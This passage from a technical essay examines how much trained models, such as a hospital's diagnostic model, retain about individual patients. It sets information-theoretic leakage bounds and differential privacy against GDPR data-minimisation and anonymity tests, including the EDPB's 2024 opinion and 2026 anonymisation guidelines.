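A related limit applies to hidden layers and other representations of a person's data. Under the security principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs. The machine learning equivalent would be a representation Z that is useful for predicting a label Y and reveals nothing else about the input X. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) defines this idea precisely and shows that it is usually impossible.

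They start from the point that anyone who learns the label also learns whatever the label implies, which they call the fundamental leakage. The representation should add nothing to this. Let S be any attribute of the person. The representation satisfies least privilege with parameter γ if, for every S, adding Z to what an attacker already knows from Y multiplies the chance of guessing S by at most 2^γ. Stadler and colleagues prove that if every label is possible for every input, then

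γ ≥ I(Y;Z).

If a label Y has one bit of entropy, predicting it from Z with an expected log-loss of 0.6 bits requires I(Y;Z) to be at least 0.4 bits. Some attribute must then be about 1.3 times easier to guess with Z than without it.

Perfect least privilege is possible if the label is an exact function of the input X, such as whether a blood-pressure reading is above 140, because the representation Z can then be the label itself. This fails with a noisy label, because Z depends only on X and cannot reproduce the noise. Suppose X is a fair bit and the label agrees with it 90% of the time. Releasing X gives 0.53 bits of information about the label, but it also shows anyone who knows the label whether that label is wrong. Now suppose an attribute has ten equally likely values, nine for people whose label is right and one for people whose label is wrong. Someone who knows only the label guesses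 the attribute correctly 10% of the time, and someone who also knows X does so 20% of the time.

The theorem shows that hiding everything except the task is impossible because some attribute leaks, but it does not identify which one. It does not rule out hiding one chosen secret, and the privacy funnel allows zero leakage in some such cases.

### Where a loss threshold becomes expensive

Both results bound I*(ℓ), the least leakage possible at a loss threshold ℓ. In Brown and colleagues' tasks, when ℓ is close to the lowest achievable loss, the weights must contain a constant fraction of the dataset, whatever the β, prior or training method. The theorem applies only near the optimum, and a looser threshold may require far less leakage.

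How low a model's error rate can go before it must retain individual records depends on the data. Suppose 80% of a hospital's new patients belong to common groups with plenty of training records. The other 20% come from 2,000 rare groups, each with one training record and 0.01% of the patients. A model that handles the common groups correctly and fails on the rare ones has an error rate of 20%, and it need not retain anything about an individual patient. To reach 10%, it must retain information from the records of 1,000 rare patients. If each record takes close to its full 10,000 bits, as in the labelling task, the weights must hold roughly 10 million bits about those patients. Each further cut of 0.1 percentage points adds about 100,000 bits.

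If only 2% of the patients were in rare groups, the model would have to retain much more about individual patients only to push its error rate below 2%. The hospital cannot work out this threshold from the loss alone, because it depends on how many patients resemble nobody else in the data.

Differential privacy cannot avoid this tradeoff either. Pure DP limits a model to ε nats of information per training record, so storing 10 million bits from 10,000 records would require an ε of at least 690, which provides practically no protection.

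This hospital differs from the cases where TRAP and similar methods cut leakage with little loss of accuracy. One difference is whether the memorised detail helps with new people. The four-digit numbers in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' mixture were random, so forgetting one applicant's number could not worsen predictions for another. In the labelling task, a rare record is the only evidence about its whole group. Another difference is how many records share a pattern. PACZero classified sentiment with a leakage budget of zero and almost no loss of accuracy, presumably because many reviews express approval in similar ways.

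The third is whether the developer knows which details are useless. The hospital knew without any training data that the Munich names did not help with follow-up plans, so it could in principle have deleted them before training and left the clinical content unchanged. In the labelling task nobody knows which bits are useless, so the model has to store them along with the useful ones. A list of protected fields therefore partly substitutes for more data, though it can't help with details that are both private and predictive, such as a history of alcohol abuse.

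When a hospital's accuracy threshold would require a model to retain a lot about individual patients, the hospital can pool records with other hospitals so that fewer patients are unique, or start from a model trained on public medical data. Otherwise it has to lower its accuracy threshold. The additional errors would fall mainly on patients with rare conditions, whose records a more accurate model would have to memorise.

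## Data-protection law and limits on retained information

A hospital in the European Union that trains a model on patient records must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Three of the GDPR's provisions have aims close to those of an information-bottleneck objective, although the regulation sets no limit in bits. Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Under Recital 26, in the explanatory text before the articles, the law does not cover anonymous information, and whether information is anonymous depends on the means somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. Article 17 gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their data.

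### "Necessary" as a loss threshold

The loss-threshold problem gives one way to interpret "necessary". The purpose determines how accurate the model must be, and among the training rules that reach that accuracy, the one that leaks least about patients retains only what is necessary. On this reading, a hospital breaches the principle if another rule could have reached the same accuracy while retaining less. This reading also covers "adequate", since a model that retains too little to diagnose anyone fails its purpose.

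The law does not set the threshold, though. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, discussed necessity in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Organisations that rely on a "legitimate interest" to process data must show that no less intrusive means would achieve their purpose just as effectively. In the earlier example of a hospital with 2,000 rare groups of patients, the model has a 20% error rate if it retains nothing about individuals and 10% if it retains the records of 1,000 rare patients. If the hospital's purpose is the most accurate diagnosis possible, the model with a 20% error rate is not equally effective, and every rare record is necessary.

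However, an EDPB footnote quotes an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who argued in a case about a German register of foreign residents that an alternative need only "perform adequately". On that view, the hospital might have to use the 20% model. The hospital's description of its purpose could therefore matter more than how well it solves the optimisation problem.

After passing the necessity test, the hospital must still weigh its interest against those of the patients, which can prevail even if the model has the lowest possible leakage at its threshold. Using health data also requires an exception under Article 9, which otherwise prohibits it.

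Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Only What's Necessary*, find that data minimisation lacks a clear mathematical definition, so they treat deciding what is "necessary" as an optimisation problem. They study the detection of unusual events in surveillance video. They drop frames, remove backgrounds and blur or mask people, then measure how well one network detects the events and how well another predicts private attributes such as skin tone and gender under each combination of settings. They discard any combination that another beats on every measure, and offer three ways to choose among the rest: pick the combination closest to an ideal score, add the scores with weights fixed in advance, or maximise detection while limiting how well private attributes can be predicted.

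The weights are less meaningful than they look, because the method first rescales each measure by its range over the settings tested. Adding a setting can therefore change how two others rank, even though their own scores stay the same. Suppose setting A scores 0.90 for detection and 0.60 for leakage, while B scores 0.80 and 0.50. If these are the only settings tested, they tie with equal weights. If the researchers add a heavily blurred setting that scores 0.50 and 0.45, B wins. If they instead add nearly unedited video that scores 0.91 and 0.95, A wins.

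A Lagrange multiplier in bits avoids this problem, but choosing one is still a value judgement. In the hospital example, each rare record takes about 10,000 bits and prevents errors for 0.01% of patients. A rule that minimises leakage plus λ times the error rate keeps the rare records if λ is above a million bits per percentage point of error and drops them if it is below. If the hospital sees 100,000 new patients a year, each rare group has ten of them. Setting λ therefore decides whether ten correct diagnoses a year for new patients justify the risk to one former patient of keeping their record in the weights. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, the hospital must be able to demonstrate compliance, so someone there has to defend the choice of λ and cannot do so by saying that the optimiser selected it.

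### Collection and storage

Data minimisation starts well before training. In *SoK*, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) survey data minimisation methods using the example of a hospital that collects records through forms and medical devices, then pays a cloud provider to train a model on them. They list six points at which an adversary could get data: intercepting training records or new patients' data, in each case either during collection or after preprocessing; breaking into the storage; and attacking the finished model. A defence designed for the finished model assumes that everyone who handles the data earlier is trustworthy.

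An information penalty on the weights limits only what the trained model retains about private data. A hospital that uses an outside provider to train a model still collects every record and sends it to the provider, and the records may be stored for years. Even if the weights contain no information about patients, a thief who breaks into the provider's storage can take all the records kept there.

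Some of the methods also give the hospital reasons to keep more data. Retraining a model without one patient's record requires everyone else's records. Checking later whether the model leaked anything about a patient requires the original dataset, including that patient's record.

Collecting fewer records can even work against a limit on what the weights retain. Morris and colleagues and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models memorise more about each record when the dataset is small. A hospital that cuts its dataset from 10,000 patients to 1,000 exposes fewer people, but probably exposes each of them more. Staab and colleagues similarly argue that removing whole records lowers the risk for the population but leaves the remaining individuals exposed. Removing useless fields, such as the names in the Munich summaries, avoids this conflict because it reduces both the stored data and what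 the weights can learn from them.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024 the Irish data-protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous, and the EDPB said it does not. Even a model that wasn't designed to output personal data may retain information from the training set "absorbed" in its parameters, and that information may be extractable. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that somebody could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Some models can never meet this standard, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice.

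The GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model as long as that operation involves no personal data. In the EDPB's view, this holds even if the developer trained the model unlawfully and anonymised it afterwards.

The EDPB lists evidence that authorities may consider, none of it decisive, including training methods that reduce overfitting, privacy-preserving techniques such as DP, the ratio of training data to parameters, and the results of attacks on the model. An information penalty could count as a method that reduces overfitting. If a model withstands known attacks, that is evidence only that it resists those attacks.

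*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* describes a training method designed with this opinion in mind. The models learn by filling in blanked-out words, and the method never blanks out a word that could identify a patient. A name recogniser finds the direct identifiers, and the method also excludes any word that occurs in only one patient's records, even an ordinary one such as "vertebra". The identifying words stay visible as context for the blanks, which the researchers consider a minor risk. This is plausible but unproven, since the Munich study looked for leaked names because they can leak even when they occur only in a model's input.

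The legal definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to cut the cost of complying with the GDPR and other digital laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission wanted the definition to state that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). They want to keep the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifiers with codes that only someone with extra information can reverse (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

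According to the *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a text, and in mid-November *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned. The existing definition applies for now.

### The release with and without one patient

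The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which update a 2014 opinion, give a more detailed test. The EDPB adopted them for public consultation on 7 July 2026, and the consultation ran until 30 October, according to the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), the Berlin authority that led the drafting. The final text may differ.

The EDPB considers data anonymous if they meet three criteria, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. No Record Isolation means that no combination of attributes in the data is unique to one person. No Linkage means that nobody can match the records to other data about the same people. No Inference means that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data. Weights contain no rows to isolate or link, so No Inference matters most for a trained model.

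An inference is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the released data, and could not have come from general knowledge or data about the general population. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from its old loan records that people with certain attributes tend to default, and infers that a new applicant with those attributes is a high risk. The conclusion affects the applicant, but the records can still be anonymous because the applicant was never in them.

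To find out whether an inference relies on one person's data, an organisation should ideally trace how someone could draw it. This is rarely possible for a neural network, so the EDPB suggests comparing two releases, one produced from the original dataset and the other from the same dataset without that person's records. The inference relies on that person's data if it works only with the first release, and draws on the population if it works equally well with both.

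Suppose a model given a patient's age, sex and town predicts diabetes with 30% probability, and a model trained without the patient's record predicts it with 29%. The first model's prediction then comes from other people's records. If a prompt with the patient's name gives 95% from the first model and 10% from the second, the first model must be using information it retained from the patient's own record.

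This is close to the comparison that DP limits, and also to the unlearning criterion, which compares a model with one retrained without the forgotten data. Training is random, so comparing a single pair of models cannot separate the patient's influence from chance. The hospital would have to train many models of each kind and compare the two groups. The EDPB also gives no number for how large a difference is acceptable. A footnote refers only to a "significantly different" belief about the person.

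Most information-bottleneck objectives minimise unconditional leakage, which can disagree with this comparison in both directions. A model trained on the village with the contaminated well carries nearly one bit about each villager's exposure, but the inference would pass because a model trained without that villager would reveal the same thing. A release that reports only whether two patients' test results match, like the two coins, carries zero bits about either patient alone. It would fail the comparison because someone who knows one result could use the release to work out the other, which they could not do if that patient's record were left out.

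Conditional leakage, the information that the weights carry about one person given everyone else's records, corresponds better to the legal test. It is zero for the villager and one bit for the matching test results, which agrees with the comparison. An objective meant to track the legal test should therefore penalise conditional leakage.

### Insignificant risk for every patient

The likelihood of identification has to be insignificant for every person in the dataset, though the EDPB does not require equal protection for everyone. A technique that identifies a single person defeats a claim of anonymity. If a hospital's model protects 9,999 patients and exposes one, the hospital has to treat the whole model as personal data unless it can handle the exposed part separately, which is hardly possible with model weights.

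An average number of bits per record does not limit what a model retains about each patient. A small enough cap on the total does, because no patient's share can exceed the total. Suppose a hospital trains on 10,000 records and wants to ensure that an attacker with even odds on a yes-or-no secret cannot be right more than 55% of the time. The bound of Xiao and Devadas guarantees this if leakage is at most about 0.005 nats. Capping total leakage at that level would let the weights hold only 0.005 nats about all 10,000 records together, too little to learn any task. Differential privacy with ε = 0.1 instead applies the same limit to each record given all the others, which would allow up to 50 nats in total if the records are independent.

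Even then, the 0.005 nats is an average over everything the training rule might have produced, while the law applies to what the hospital actually released. The rule that publishes a patient's 30-bit secret one time in 30, and a blank otherwise, leaks one bit on average. Nothing can be inferred if the hospital released the blank, but if it released the secret, the low average does not protect the patient.

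The attacker's certainty also matters. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of all the employees of a large organisation but gets only one right and cannot tell which, so the technique is not effective enough to violate No Inference. By this logic, a noisy copy of the 30-bit secret that is right 4.2% of the time might well satisfy No Inference, although it also leaks one bit.

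An attacker's background knowledge is also a problem for limits in bits. The EDPB asks for whom the data should be anonymous and what those parties could find out. They may include rogue employees, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals as well as the intended recipient. Organisations should not assume that someone lacks the motivation to identify people, and a contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition. A limit on I(W;D_p) holds however much computing power these parties have, which is an advantage over an attack test. But it assumes that they know nothing related to the secret, and a patient's neighbour or insurer probably does.

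The EDPB also allows a simplified approach that ignores differences between parties, at the risk of treating anonymous data as personal. A bound that holds for any background knowledge fits this approach best.

### Formal, empirical and indirect evidence

An authority has to decide how much weight to give a bound, a test or a description of the training. The EDPB asks organisations to document their testing but does not explain how to judge it. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of evidence. Formal evidence is a mathematical guarantee that leakage stays below a stated limit, whatever else the recipient knows. Empirical evidence comes from attacks. Indirect evidence, such as documentation of how the developer trained the model, supports a judgement without measuring leakage.

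The information-bottleneck results and their relatives fall under all three headings, and often under a weaker one than their mathematics suggests.

| Result | Type of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact draw from a Gibbs distribution with a fixed prior | Formal, through DP | Impractical for large networks |
| PACZero's limit of one bit per training step | Formal | 1,000 steps allow 1,000 bits, enough for 33 secrets of 30 bits |
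| KL penalty with the noise left in the released weights | Formal only if it holds for any background knowledge | Usually far too large, and an average over datasets |
| KL penalty for noise that the released weights lack | Indirect | Describes weights that nobody released |
| Scrubbing bound of 43 bits per image | Indirect | Computed from one random seed |
| Memorised bits measured by compression | Empirical | May miss information that another method would find |

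A formal guarantee can still be too weak to be useful. Brännvall and colleagues describe a hospital that releases a logistic regression, a simple model, trained on several thousand patients. The hospital argues that its documentation is enough to show low risk. It could also calculate how much information the model can hold. Ten coefficients of 32 bits each hold at most 320 bits, or an average of 0.08 bits per patient if there are 4,000 patients. This limit is certain, and establishing it doesn't require testing an attack on the model. But 320 bits could hold ten 30-bit secrets, so the limit supports the hospital's argument without proving that the risk is low for each patient.

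DP gives the clearest formal evidence, but nobody has settled which parameter values are low enough. The EDPB's guidelines do not mention DP, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data-protection authority that has set such values. They also point out that the strength of the guarantee depends on whether it covers a single record or all of one person's data. For a patient with ten admission records, a guarantee of ε per record becomes 10ε.

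Empirical leakage tests have a detection limit. If a membership test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, it would flag about one of 1,000 training records by chance, so a few genuine leaks would not stand out. A result at chance level therefore shows only that any leakage was too small for the test to detect. Brännvall and colleagues want developers to validate a test in advance on cases where they know the answer, for example by planting records in the training data and checking whether the test finds them. The test report would state the detection limit, bias and uncertainty, and give results for the most vulnerable records.

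If a hospital attacks one patient's record in 100 repeated experiments and never succeeds, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Whether 3% is insignificant is a legal question that matters for each patient's claim to protection. The test also covers only the attack the hospital tried.

Brännvall and colleagues see formal bounds and validated attacks as complementary evidence. A bound gives an upper limit on leakage and an attack gives a lower limit, so the true figure lies between them. For scrubbing and most KL penalties, the gap between the two is very large. If the bound is 43 bits per record and the attack finds almost nothing, the developer has little idea which is closer to the true leakage.

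### Releasing weights or answering queries

A hospital that wants to share its model can publish the weights or answer queries about new patients. The EDPB accepts that the assessment may differ between a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods, and an internal one that only employees can use. It also wants the assessment to consider direct access to the model. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the 2026 guidelines do not settle whether the data under test are a model's weights or its answers.

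A service that returns only short answers limits how much each query can leak, regardless of what the model's weights retain. The hospital can also limit the number of queries, refuse suspicious ones, or retrain the model if someone discovers a better attack. But an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and attacks that see only the predicted label sometimes succeed. Even if the hospital shuts down the service, the attacker still has the answers and can apply a stronger attack to them later.

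The EDPB wants organisations to take foreseeable technical developments into account, and data that become identifiable count as personal again. It recommends periodic reassessment, but a hospital that finds a problem after publishing a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Brännvall and colleagues suggest testing with a stronger attacker than expected. This leaves a margin for attackers with more information or computing power, but perhaps not for a new kind of attack.

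The best argument for a limit in bits is that a valid bound on the information in the released weights will still hold as attacks improve, whereas an attack test from 2026 may be worthless against the attacks of 2030. However, a bound that assumed the attacker had no background knowledge could fail if, say, an insurer's database leaked.

Weights that are kept private are still part of the assessment. In one of the EDPB's examples, even a research institute with strong security considers that hackers or accidental recipients might obtain its table of patient data. The institute then asks whether any of them would know that a particular person was in the table. A hospital with a hosted model could reason the same way about stolen weights.

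### Erasure after release

A patient's erasure request may extend to a model's weights unless the model is anonymous, in which case it contains no personal data of theirs to erase. The EDPB explicitly leaves erasure obligations out of its guidelines, so they do not settle whether approximate unlearning would satisfy Article 17.

Comparing models trained with and without a patient's data gives a natural standard, because retraining without that data produces the second model. But meeting the standard for one patient does not show that it is met for the others, and the model as a whole may remain personal data. Brännvall and colleagues add that removing some records can leave the remaining ones more exposed.

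They also describe a case in which the standard is impossible to check. A company tests its model for membership inference, finds no significant leakage on average, releases the model and deletes the training data. A person then withdraws consent and asks for erasure. The earlier test has little power to detect leakage about one individual, and the company can no longer train a version without that person's data because it deleted the records, which was good practice under the storage rules.

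When the original data are gone, the EDPB lets an organisation argue that an inference could have come from general knowledge or from the population at large. This argument would be easy to make for a common condition but hard for a rare one. Brännvall and colleagues leave open whether limiting what the model learns during training, and testing it before release, is better than unlearning afterwards. For published weights, there is little choice but to limit and test before release, because unlearning does not change the copies that other people already hold.
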